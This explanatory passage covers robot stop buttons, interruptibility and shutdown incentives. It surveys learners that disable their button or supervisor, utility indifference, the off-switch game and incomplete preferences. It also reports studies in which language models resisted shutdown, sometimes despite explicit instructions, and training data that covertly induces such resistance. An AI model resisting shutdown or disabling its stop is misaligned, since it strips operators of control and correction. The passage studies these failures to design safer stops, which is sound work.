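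In a third task, a supervisor first simulated the robot's policy and stopped the real robot if the simulated one cheated. Q-learning cheated both in the simulation and in reality, and the supervisor caught it every time. The evolution strategy learned to cheat only in reality and scored higher, but Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning is preferable here because its cheating reveals the flaw in the reward.

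Researchers still use the off-switch grid. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes it among its tasks for language models, and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives its agents a description of the grid that doesn't mention safety. A different simulation, in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), lets a learner disable a supervisor whose stops interrupt its reward. The learner often switched the supervisor off in all five training runs of each version with stops, but almost never did in the versions with correction.

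### Learning from other robots' stops

A robot can also learn from stops that happen to other robots. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is too close, because he fears a collision. Nobody interrupts Bob's car, but it still learns to follow Adam's too closely, because Adam then doesn't brake and both cars go faster. When snow covers the road and Adam needs to brake, he can't do so safely.

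Making each car safely interruptible doesn't solve this, because when Adam brakes, Bob's car experiences it as a change in its surroundings. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore propose a new definition of safe interruptibility with two requirements. Interruptions must still let every robot explore enough, and they must not affect what a robot learns from a given combination of state and actions. Q-learning can meet these requirements if each robot sees what all the others do. If a robot sees only its own actions, it learns the others' interrupted behaviour as if it were normal.

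El Mhamdi and colleagues propose that robots detect one another's interruptions and discard the observations made during them. In a warehouse, each robot would therefore have to broadcast its stops to the others. Discarding only these observations is safer than deleting whole episodes, because the researchers prove that the remaining observations show the same chances of moving from one state to another as if nobody had interrupted. But the robots must discard an observation because of an interruption, not because of the state it led to, or that state would disappear from what they learn.

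### Switching to a simulation

Riedl and Harrison (2017) propose in *Enter the Matrix* that the stop be hidden from the learning program. When someone presses the stop button, the physical robot halts and the operator can steer it away by remote control. Meanwhile, the learning program receives simulated images and sensor readings and controls a simulated robot. It keeps earning simulated reward, so the interruption causes no loss of reward for it to learn from.

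In a test of this, a robot on a small grid earned 10 points for each step in one square and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated person sometimes pressed a stop button and moved the robot away.

| Set-up | Score in 1,000 steps | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | Stayed on the job |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | Walked back to the job each time |
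| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Learned to disable the button |
| Switch to a simulation | 9,967 | Left the button alone |

The robot in the third row used Q-learning, which seems to contradict Orseau and Armstrong's theorem. The likely explanation is that the learner treated being moved as something that happened to it rather than as its own action.

The score in the last row includes points the physical robot didn't earn. The robot spent 263 steps away from its job, losing 11 points on each, so its real work was worth only about 7,100 points.

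Handing control back is difficult. If the learner returned to the physical robot at once, it would suddenly be far from its job and lose reward on the way back. Riedl and Harrison therefore keep the learner in the simulation while a copy of the program, with learning switched off, drives the physical robot back to work. In a variant of the test without this step, the robot learned to disable the button every time.

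Riedl and Harrison acknowledge that they have no proof the method always works. They note that the robot may learn to avoid the button if the task is harder in the simulation than in reality, or to seek it if the task is easier in the simulation. They also say the method offers no guarantee if the robot can inspect and change its own code.

Using the simulation with a factory robot raises further problems. The simulated robot might place boxes 38 to 45 while the real arm stands still, so the program must keep the simulated count separate from the real one. The copy that drives the robot back to work must not start moving it until a person has restarted the robot. The simulation also needs a running computer, so it can't help in a power cut.

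### Handing control back in mid-flight

A stop can also disrupt a robot that has finished learning. Some trained policies have a short-term memory, a set of numbers that summarises what the robot has recently observed and done. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to such a policy when somebody else briefly takes over. Their simulated drone flew through a square area with ten other moving aircraft. It could detect at most three of them at a time and often had no signal showing where its destination was, so it relied heavily on its memory.

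During an override, the memory kept updating based on manoeuvres the policy hadn't chosen. The researchers flew pairs of flights that differed only in whether there was an override. To separate the effect of the memory from that of the changed position, they copied the memory from the interrupted flight into the uninterrupted one. This alone raised the collision rate by 4.6%. Clearing the memory when the policy regained control made collisions more frequent, because it also removed useful information.

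The length of the longest unbroken override mattered more than the total override time. After a single two-second override, the interrupted drone failed and its twin succeeded in about 48% of pairs. When the researchers split the same two seconds into four parts, this fell to about 30%.

Conrad and colleagues improved the policy by also giving it the action it had last proposed and a signal showing whether somebody had overridden it. During training, the overridden steps didn't count for or against the actions the policy had proposed. The researchers still used those steps to train the policy's memory and its estimates of future reward, which avoided the bias that comes from deleting interrupted episodes. In the main comparison, the collision rate after an override fell from 15% to between 4% and 6%, depending on the design.

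The improved policies also did better when a person took over, although the tests used only one operator and simulated flights. The drone never stood still, so the results don't apply directly to a paused robot arm. If an arm's policy pauses along with its motors, the policy's memory stays the same, but a box or a person may have moved in the meantime. A signal showing how long the pause lasted might help the policy rely less on old observations.

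## How a planning robot values a pause and an erasure

A robot that learns by trial and error has to experience stops before they can change its behaviour, but a planning robot can take them into account in advance. It uses a model of its surroundings to predict the results of its actions, and chooses the plan with the highest predicted total reward. If the model includes the stop button, the robot can predict how much reward it would lose from a press.

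Suppose a robot gets 1 point for each box it puts on a pallet. It places no boxes while it stands still, so a plan in which somebody stops it scores lower than one in which nobody does. The lower score doesn't depend on a fear of being switched off or a built-in survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats co-author Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

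The palletizing program from the earlier sections has no model of the button and no action that could affect it, so it can't evaluate a stop. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) write in *Corrigibility* that simple programs are easy to shut down, and that the difficulty begins when a program is capable enough to consider ways of preventing shutdown.

### What each stop costs

Suppose the robot places one box per step, and its discount factor is 0.99, so each step of delay makes a reward worth 1% less. If it could work forever, its future would be worth

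1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

A ten-step pause delays all of this reward by ten steps. Its value falls from 100 to 0.99¹⁰ × 100 ≈ 90.4, a loss of 9.6, or about 10.

Suppose a power cut erases the robot's map and everything it has learned since its last save. It restarts at once but works badly until it relearns what it lost. If its future after the restart is worth 60 instead of 100, the erasure has lowered the value of that future by 40. A pause of about 51 steps would lower it by the same amount, because 0.99⁵¹ is about 0.6.

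| Stop | Value of the future afterwards | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-step pause | 90.4 | 9.6 |
| Erasure with a recent checkpoint | 95 | 5 |
| Erasure with an old checkpoint | 60 | 40 |
| Permanent shutdown | 0 | 100 |

The figure of 95 is also an assumption, but it shows that a robot that has just saved its state may lose less value from having its memory erased than from standing still for ten steps.

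These losses affect what the robot does to avoid a stop. Suppose somebody stops it half the time at a certain doorway, and taking a detour loses it 8 points. If the stop is a ten-step pause, the robot loses 4.8 points on average at the doorway, so it goes through. If the stop is an erasure that loses it 40 points, it loses 20 on average and takes the detour. A smaller loss from being stopped therefore weakens the robot's incentive to avoid the stop, but doesn't remove it. If the detour lost it only 2 points, the robot would take it to avoid the pause as well.

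### What the sum assumes

The sum assumes that the work waits for the robot. If a truck leaves during the pause, the robot may lose the reward for the whole delivery. The sum also assumes that the robot counts the steps it spends paused. On htnl's machine, the program's timers did not advance during a stop. A planner with such a clock would count no delay, so it would calculate no loss from a pause.

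The rewards must also be positive overall. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier design in which every reward was negative except for a reward of zero after shutdown. A robot with these rewards would switch itself off as soon as it could. Leike and colleagues make the more general point that if being shut down is worth 0, a robot can gain by avoiding shutdown when its expected future reward is positive and by seeking it when that reward is negative.

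The sum also leaves out any benefit of stopping. If the stop prevents a collision that would lose the robot 50 points, even the erasure is worth accepting. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that an agent can have several goals, such as respecting what people want, and that some of them may count against staying switched on. Even if staying on would help with one goal, we would need to know the agent's other goals and the weight of each before concluding that it will resist shutdown.

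Some of the best-known mathematical arguments about shutdown concern permanent stops. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about an agent that doesn't discount the future much. If a set of rewards makes shutdown the agent's best choice, swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to makes shutdown a worse choice. The theorem assumes that the agent can never leave shutdown. A paused robot goes back to work, so the theorem doesn't show that it would avoid a pause.

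Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training is equally likely to produce any set of rewards that fits the training examples. Thorstad finds this implausible, because an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino garden snake, even if it has never seen one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to an earlier argument of this kind. Knowing how an agent would behave under most rearrangements of its values reveals little about how it will behave with the values it has.

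### Paying the robot for a stop

Soares and colleagues reject penalizing a robot for interfering with its stop button, because the robot would still gain from avoiding the stop and so would have a reason to look for methods that the penalty doesn't cover.

Utility indifference is meant to remove what a robot gains by preventing a stop. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI whose overseers keep explosives ready in case it turns against them. The AI would have a reason to take control of the detonator unless it was indifferent to whether the overseers used it. A robot's designers can create this indifference by giving the robot as much reward when it is stopped as it would have earned by carrying on.

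A fixed payment wouldn't work for long. If working is worth 100 and a stop pays 60, the robot gains by preventing the stop. If the stop pays 120, the robot gains by causing it, perhaps by misbehaving until somebody presses the button. Even a payment of exactly 100 would soon be wrong, because the robot's prospects change as it works. Soares and colleagues therefore study a payment that adjusts to each action. Let *U*_N be the value of normal work, and *U*_S a value that rewards the robot for shutting down properly. If somebody presses the button, the robot gets *U*_S + *f*, where

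*f* = E[*U*_N if nobody presses] − E[*U*_S if somebody presses]

E is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes. If *U*_S is the value of the robot's future after the stop, *f* is 9.6 for the pause and 40 for the erasure. Both outcomes are then worth 100, so the robot gains nothing by avoiding either.

But the robot then has no reason to prepare for a stop. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody will stop it in a way that erases its memory. Saving a checkpoint lowers the robot's score by 0.5 points and raises the value of a restart from 60 to 95. An ordinary planner would save, because the checkpoint adds 3.5 points on average, more than the 0.5 it loses. The indifferent robot expects 100 points whether or not anyone stops it, so it would skip the save and keep the 0.5 points. This example isn't in *Corrigibility*, but it follows from a theorem there that the robot,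 before anyone presses the button, acts exactly as if nobody will. Its designers would need a separate program to decide when to save.

Soares and colleagues give a more serious example, in which an agent writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent wouldn't accept any inconvenience, however slight, to make the machines obey the stop button. They note that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but that it still makes an agent act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles.

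The adjusted reward for a button press can also give the robot a reason to press its own button. Suppose it will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of normal work, given an unpressed button, is 10. The reward for a press rises to match, and the robot expects 10 points whichever way the coin lands. It therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't make heads more likely.

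Soares and colleagues also point out that a proper shutdown is hard to define. If an agent runs on one computer and has done little in the outside world, it could save its state to disk and turn off the power. But if it is putting up a building, stopping all its machines at once might endanger people nearby, and taking the building down safely could keep parts of the agent running for days.

### Asking a person first

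Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest another approach, in which the robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. In their off-switch game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the robot plans to start a fifth layer of boxes. It estimates a 0.6 chance that this will be useful, worth +10, and a 0.4 chance that it will crush the boxes below, worth −10. The person knows which will happen.

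| Robot's choice | If the layer is useful | If it crushes boxes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask and wait | 10 | 0, because the person stops it | 6 |

If *U* is the value of the action, acting is worth E[*U*], which is 2 here, and asking is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is 6. The robot gains 4 points by leaving the off switch alone, because the person stops it only when stopping is better. If the robot were certain that the fifth layer was useful, both choices would be worth 10, so it would gain nothing by asking.

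But people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, asking is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

Asking is still better than acting if the person is wrong less than 40% of the time. But if the robot is 95% sure that the layer is useful, acting is worth 9 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so the robot bypasses the person if their error rate is above 5%. In this example, the robot asks only if the person's error rate is lower than the robot's estimate of its own chance of being wrong. A wrongly confident robot, which most needs correcting, is therefore the least likely to ask.

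Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes ignore the person. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. They also model a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, an assumption that favors their proposal more than a fixed error rate would. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what an irrational person wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the person isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough.

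Soares and colleagues raise a different objection. Suppose the designers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and leave it to find out what satisfies them. It might work out which drugs have the strongest effect. Because it is uncertain only about such details and takes the mistaken goal for granted, it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

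The game also leaves out the time a person needs to answer. In the earlier example, the robot loses almost 1 point for each step it waits. It gains 4 points by asking about the fifth layer, so it would wait only about four steps before acting was worth more.

The robot can also learn from a stop request that it may be in danger. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting from the street but drops it when told to. Suppose that, after somebody presses the button, the robot estimates a 20% chance of a collision in which it would lose 100 points. Carrying on is then worth 80 points. The robot would accept a pause, which is worth 90.4, but not an erasure, which is worth 60. It would accept the erasure only if it put the chance of a collision above 40%.

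The same calculation can influence the operator. An operator who knows that a stop will wipe the robot's map of the building may hesitate to press the button over a small worry, whereas a pause does little harm if the worry turns out to be unfounded.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a similar game by adding a shutdown instruction to each action. One of its conditions is that preferences about the work and preferences about shutdown must not depend on each other.

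### Comparing only lives of equal length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes giving the robot incomplete preferences. In his terms, a robot's life lasts from when it starts until its final shutdown. The robot should have preferences between lives of the same length, such as preferring one in which it places more boxes. But it should have no preference between lives of different lengths, however many boxes it places in each.

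A robot with Thornley's preferences would still have no preference between a short life and a long one if the long one gained an extra box, and would choose between them at random. If it instead valued the two lives equally, one extra box would make it prefer the long one, and it might then resist shutdown.

Suppose the robot can block its button at the cost of one step's work. Somebody may shut it down after 10 steps or leave it running for 50:

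| | Boxes if it runs for 10 steps | Boxes if it runs for 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 10 | 50 |
| Blocks the button | 9 | 49 |

If blocking the button raises the chance of a long life from 50% to 90%, an ordinary planner blocks the button, because it then expects 45 boxes instead of 30. Thornley's robot compares blocking with not blocking separately for each length of life. In both cases it would get one box fewer by blocking, so it doesn't block the button.

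According to Thorstad, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small learning programs in this way in 2026. The programs collected coins on a grid and could step on a button to make the game last longer. Training rewarded them for varying the length of the game. They learned to choose each available length almost equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had.

Thorstad objects that this can waste a lot of useful work. Suppose a program can collect 1 coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An ordinary program always chooses the long game, while Cullen's chooses each game half the time and averages 50.5 coins. The loss has no upper limit, because the long game could contain any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues measure a program's usefulness only against the best possible result for the same length of game, and they recognise that this isn't the everyday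 measure.

The button in this game determines the game's length with certainty. This matters to an operator because the program then chooses at random between two lengths and prolongs the game about half the time. In the table above, the robot can only change the chances of each length and loses something by blocking the button, so it has a reason never to block it.

Thornley designed the proposal for a final shutdown, and his definition works less well for a pause. For example, a robot might compare two lives of 50 steps, one with a ten-step pause and 40 boxes, the other with no pause and 50 boxes. Because the lives are the same length, the robot prefers the one with more boxes, which gives it a reason to avoid being paused. Designers could leave paused steps out of the count, which would make the lives 40 and 50 steps long and remove the preference.

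How a robot values an erasure also depends on how its life is defined. If its life continues after the restart, it has a reason to avoid losing its memory. If the restart counts as a new life, the erasure only ends the old one early, and the robot wouldn't give up anything to prevent it. Designers who want a robot to treat all stops alike therefore have to define how long its life lasts under every kind of stop, as well as train it on the preference.

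### Memory in a robot run by a language model

Some robots now plan with a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text and often images. The model writes instructions that other software turns into movements. These robots' memory is spread across three places.

The model's weights are its learned parameters. They normally stay the same while the robot works, so restarting the robot doesn't change them. The working context is the material the model is currently using, such as its orders, recent camera images and the steps of its plan. Stored notes are files that the robot's software saves and can give back to the model later.

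| Stop | Weights | Working context | Stored notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Kept | Kept, but camera images go out of date | Kept |
| Protective or emergency stop | Kept | Usually kept, unless the program starts again with an empty context | Kept |
| Orderly shutdown | Kept | Lost unless the software saves it first | Kept |
| Power cut | Kept | Lost if it was in the robot's RAM | Kept as of the last completed save |
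| Retirement of the model | Out of use; the developer may keep a copy | Lost unless the software passes it on | Kept, but a different model reads them |

These are the usual results, but they depend on where the model runs. If it runs in a data centre, its working context may survive when the robot loses power. That context may be out of date when the robot restarts, for example if it records the gripper as holding a box that has since been dropped.

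Losing the context can be dangerous even if the weights and notes are intact. Suppose a supervisor tells a warehouse robot that the floor in aisle 4 is wet, and then the power fails. After a restart, the weights still encode that wet floors are slippery, but if nobody wrote the warning into the notes, the robot has no record that this floor is wet. Safety instructions should therefore go into the notes as soon as people give them. Each note should also include the time, or the robot may keep avoiding aisle 4 long after the floor has dried.

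A robot's owner can lose access to the weights if the developer retires the model. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* repeats this promise and adds that the company hopes to make past models publicly available again.

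Anthropic's reasons include the value of old models to users and researchers and, most speculatively, the possible interests of the models themselves. Another reason is safety, because some Claude models behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Anthropic also promised to interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but it did not promise to act on those preferences. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired that model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users.

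Keeping the weights makes it possible to undo a retirement, so retirement is more like a pause of unknown length than an erasure. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the planner in the earlier example would value a future worth 100 at less than 1 after a 500-step pause, so it would rate a pause that long almost as low as permanent shutdown. The promise to keep the weights would make more difference to a planner that discounted the future less. It covers only the weights, so a robot's owner still has to back up its notes and working context.

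### Evidence from language models

In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Ten physical trials are too few to show whether the two rates really differ. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) found similar behaviour among thirteen models doing simple tasks on a computer.

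Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that unclear instructions explain the results of the earlier computer experiments. The models had orders to finish a set of maths problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, resistance disappeared in all three models they tested. The models also complied every time if the shutdown came after they had finished the task. This fits the planner's calculation, because a stop can't reduce the reward when there is none left to earn.

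A one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated part of this work with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 with clearer ones. Zero in 100 is encouraging but still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

However, clearer wording worked less well on some models. Thorstad reports that one user instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. A much stronger version, which put shutdown above every other instruction, reduced Grok 4's resistance to 2%. Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and comes before the user's request. A robot's maker would probably put such a rule there. Some models interfered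 with shutdown in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly told not to.

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Palisade considered both survival behaviour and unclear instructions as explanations but wrote that they "can't be the whole explanation". Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the robot dog's resistance but didn't eliminate it in simulation. The DeepMind explanation probably accounts for much of what happened on the computer tasks. This is only partly reassuring for a robot, because people often give conflicting orders at work, such as to finish a pallet before the truck arrives and to stop whenever somebody asks.

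One of the DeepMind tests comes close to comparing a temporary stop with a permanent one. In one version, the researchers told the models that the machine would shut down. In another, they added that this would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. The models complied every time in both versions, so the test couldn't show whether they would resist one more than the other. The milder version was also a shutdown, not a pause with a promise to resume. In a better test, researchers would tell a robot in some trials that it would resume in ten minutes with its context intact, and in others that it would lose everything. They would also need a task in which the robot sometimes resists, so that they could compare how often it did so in each case.

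The models Schlatter and colleagues name, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. Newer models may have quite different rates, since the rates varied so much between models and with small changes in wording.

Further training can change them too. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automatic search to find 6,575 sets of training examples that look ordinary but make a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, including resistance to shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the sets identified the side effect in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A company that trains a robot's model on its own warehouse records could therefore change how the robot responds to a stop without noticing. The company should repeat its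 stop tests after every such update, and use a stop that works outside the robot's software in case the model fails a test.

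## Keeping the operator's stop unconditional

A robot that has time to save its state keeps its map, its count of boxes and its log. But if a stop has to wait for the save, anything that slows the save also delays the stop. Suppose the palletizing controller needed 25 s to write its memory to disk, and the stop button took effect only afterwards. The arm would keep moving for 25 s after somebody pressed the button, long enough to place two more boxes, and it might never stop if the disk failed.

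A competent designer wouldn't wire an emergency stop this way, but could easily make the same mistake in a shutdown procedure, when nobody seems to be in danger. The Mars rover Spirit stayed on all night because its shutdown program was waiting for a lock that another program never released. A planning robot that gains from staying on could also prolong its save, so it shouldn't decide when the save is finished.

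### A save with a time limit

The usual solution is to stop the motors without waiting for anything, then give the computer a fixed time to save. A timer outside the computer's software enforces the limit.

After an ordinary emergency stop, the computer can stay on for as long as anyone needs it. The time limit matters when the operator wants the computer off too, perhaps because it has been sending strange commands. Take the arm from the stopping-distance example, which comes to rest 0.6 s after the press, and a save of 500 MB at 20 MB/s:

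| Time after the press | Motors | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The drives receive the stop signal | Receives a signal to save, and the 30 s timer starts |
| 0.6 s | The arm is at rest | Halts its programs |
| 0.8 s | Power is off at the latest, and the brakes are closed | Starts writing its state to disk |
| 25.8 s | Off | Normally finishes the save |
| 30 s | Off | Loses power, whether or not it has finished |

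The timer that backs up a category 1 stop sets the 0.8 s limit. The signal to the computer is one-way. The computer can detect that the countdown has begun, but it has no connection for resetting or extending the timer.

Such a timer can work without any software. Suppose the computer's power passes through a relay, a switch that stays closed while current flows through its coil. Pressing the button disconnects the coil from its supply, so that only a capacitor still feeds it. The capacitor's voltage then falls as

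*V* = *V*₀ · e^(−*t*/(*RC*))

where *R* is the resistance of the coil and *C* the capacitance. If the voltage starts at 24 V and the relay opens at 12 V, the relay holds for *RC* · ln 2. A coil of 1,000 ohms and a capacitor of 0.043 farads give about 30 s.

If the capacitor ages and loses 30% of its capacitance, the relay opens after 21 s. If the coil breaks, it opens at once. Either fault can cause data loss, but neither keeps the computer running. The relay's contacts could still weld together, so a careful designer would put two relays in series and test them regularly.

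The hold-up energy also has to last for the whole time limit. The capacitor bank in the earlier example runs a 40 W computer for 31 s, so the save could finish even if the mains failed just as somebody pressed the button.

When the save has a time limit, the controller should first write the box count, the place in the program and the joint angles, which take up a few kilobytes and reach flash within milliseconds. The end of the log should come next and the map last. If a worn drive writes only 10 MB/s, it will have saved about 290 of the 500 MB after 30 s, so the count and the log are safe but the new map is incomplete. If the program was writing the map to a temporary file, the old map is still intact, and the robot loses only what it has mapped since the previous save.

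A longer time limit wouldn't make the arm more dangerous, because its motors are off, but it would keep a faulty computer running longer and need more reserve energy. If saves often run out of time, it is probably better to save more often during normal work, so that less remains to write at the end.

### When 30 seconds is too long

If somebody is touching a live part, or the cabinet is on fire, all the power has to go off at once. Emergency switching-off, which is distinct from an emergency stop, is meant for these cases. The robot therefore needs a second control, usually its main switch, that can cut the power without waiting for the save.

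A main switch that cuts only the mains leaves the reserve supply, a capacitor bank or battery, powering the computer. The 10-farad bank holds 2,880 J at 24 V. That voltage is unlikely to give anyone a shock, but a damaged cable could short-circuit the bank and add heat to a fire. An emergency switch should therefore disconnect the reserve as well. On a mobile robot, the switch should sit close to the battery, because the cable between them stays live. Some parts remain dangerous for a while even after the power is disconnected, which is why KUKA's cabinet carries a warning to wait 180 s.

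Switching everything off affects the robot's memory in the same way as a power cut. A rescuer shouldn't have to think about that, and doesn't need to if the controller saves data atomically and can restart from the last complete save.

Another objection is that a misbehaving controller with 30 s of power can do harm without moving the robot's arm. It might start a conveyor, send false positions to other robots or delete the backups on a server. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, it could send 375 MB in that time. Even without an intruder, a program stuck in a loop can send thousands of commands by mistake.

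The safety circuit can prevent this by disconnecting, at 0 s, both the network and the outputs that control other machines. The computer can then write only to its own disk, so a robot that keeps its notes on a server can't update them. The other machines must stop or wait when they no longer receive signals from the robot. The engineers also lose their remote view of the robot when they may want it most.

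Even with the network disconnected, a faulty controller could overwrite its log on the local disk. A separate recorder that accepts new entries but has no command for changing old ones would preserve the evidence. If the operators suspect that somebody has broken into the controller, they may prefer to cut its power immediately, although this erases any traces of the intruder in RAM.

### Stops that escalate

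A robot that loses contact with its operator may have a minor network problem or a serious fault, and at first it can't tell which. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* describes how Spot can respond in stages. A program gives the robot a list of actions, each with a delay, and then keeps checking in. Every check-in sets the timer back to zero. Boston Dynamics gives this example:

| Time since the last check-in | Action |
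|---|---|
| 10 s | Record an event |
| 15 s | Begin AutoReturn, in which Spot walks back the way it came |
| 25 s | Shut off motor power |
| 60 s | Turn off the robot |

A five-second network dropout has no effect under this schedule. A robot that walks back into range after 20 seconds can continue its work with its memory intact. The more disruptive actions come later, when the lost connection is unlikely to be a brief dropout.

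The delays have to be compatible. Spot has 10 s between starting its return and losing motor power, so at 1 m/s it can cover about 10 m. If it had kept walking forward for the 15 s between losing contact and starting its return, it would stop 5 m short of the place where it lost contact. Movement commands that expire after a short time would prevent this.

Between 25 s and 60 s, the motors are off and the computer is still on, which leaves 35 s for saving. One available action cuts power to the motors and computers immediately, but none shuts the computers down in an orderly way. Programs on the robot should therefore finish saving before the last step, as they would before a power cut.

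This schedule suits a lost connection, when nobody has asked for a stop. An operator who presses a stop button can't wait 25 s, so the button has to bypass the early stages.

Keepalive is also less independent than a relay. Its timer runs on the robot's own clock, and Spot can operate without a Keepalive schedule. If the controlling program freezes, its check-ins stop and the scheduled actions begin. But programs can remove a schedule at any time, so a faulty program could prevent those actions. Spot can also remove a schedule automatically when it issues a new lease, the permission to control the robot. The program that takes over should then supply its own schedule.

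China's standards framework for humanoids also covers lost connections. According to Robotics and Automation News (2026), under the framework a robot should default to a safe state, such as freezing in place or slowly lowering its arms. Standing drains a two-legged robot's battery, so a robot that freezes upright still needs to sit or lie down before the battery runs out.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends a similar escalation for AI agents, from slowing and pausing them to isolating them and finally shutting them down. It advises developers to keep the stop outside the agent's own reasoning and give control of it to the system the agent runs on. A relay timer meets this condition better than Keepalive does, because no program can change the timer.

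Under the consensus, operators should also be able to reverse what an agent has done. This is harder with a robot. A computer can restore a deleted file from a copy, but a robot arm has to move again to take box 37 back off the pallet, and somebody may be leaning over the pallet by then. Reversal should therefore be a new task that a person starts after resetting the stop. A software agent can usually pause between two steps without harm, but a humanoid that pauses in mid-stride may fall.

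### Buttons that people avoid or overuse

Even a reliable emergency stop protects people less if they hesitate to press it. Suppose recovering from a stop on the palletizing line takes 20 minutes, because the program loses its place and the operator has to clear the pallet. If something looks slightly wrong ten times a week, stopping each time would take up 200 minutes. Many operators would watch for a moment first, and an arm moving at 1 m/s travels 2 m in two seconds. If the robot kept its count and needed only 30 s to resume, the ten stops would take up 5 minutes in total, and the operator could act on a suspicion without losing much time. Saving the robot's state therefore makes people safer as well as reducing their work.

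Disruptive stops also tempt people to bypass safeguards. If opening the gate ends the program, a worker who clears 20 jams a shift may tape a spare magnet to the gate switch so the controller registers the gate as closed. The robot then keeps running with the gate open, and the next person to walk in may not know. A switch that responds only to its own coded magnet makes this harder, but the worker still has the same reason to try. A program that resumes safely after the gate closes, as htnl wanted, removes much of that reason.

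Some operators make the opposite mistake and use the emergency stop as an off switch, since the red button is large and close at hand. This may leave a box hanging from the gripper overnight. Workers who release a latched button every morning may also stop asking why it was pressed, and may one day release it while a colleague is inside the cell.

The normal stop that ISO's 2025 robot standard requires is partly meant to reduce this misuse. IBF Solutions gives no figures on how common the misuse is, so it is hard to judge how much the new function will help. A factory could check its own records. For example, if 45 of the 60 emergency stops in a month came within five minutes of the end of a shift, operators were probably using the button for routine shutdowns. The normal stop also has to be convenient, because people will probably keep pressing the red button if the alternative takes four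 menus and a minute of waiting.

### Legal duties in Europe

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A humanoid on a staircase may need a few seconds to reach a safe state after somebody presses the button. The article doesn't require the system to save its data.

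For most robots, however, this duty no longer applies directly. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) from EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will become part of the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them. EUROGIP notes that the aim is to reorganise the duties without removing them, but that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

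The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. New robots may therefore have to meet its general rules on stopping for up to about 18 months before its additional AI requirements are in place.

Some robots could still fall under the AI Act because of how they are used. A patrol robot that identifies people by their faces might be one. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the amendment postponed the duties for the Act's list of high-risk uses by 16 months, to December 2027.

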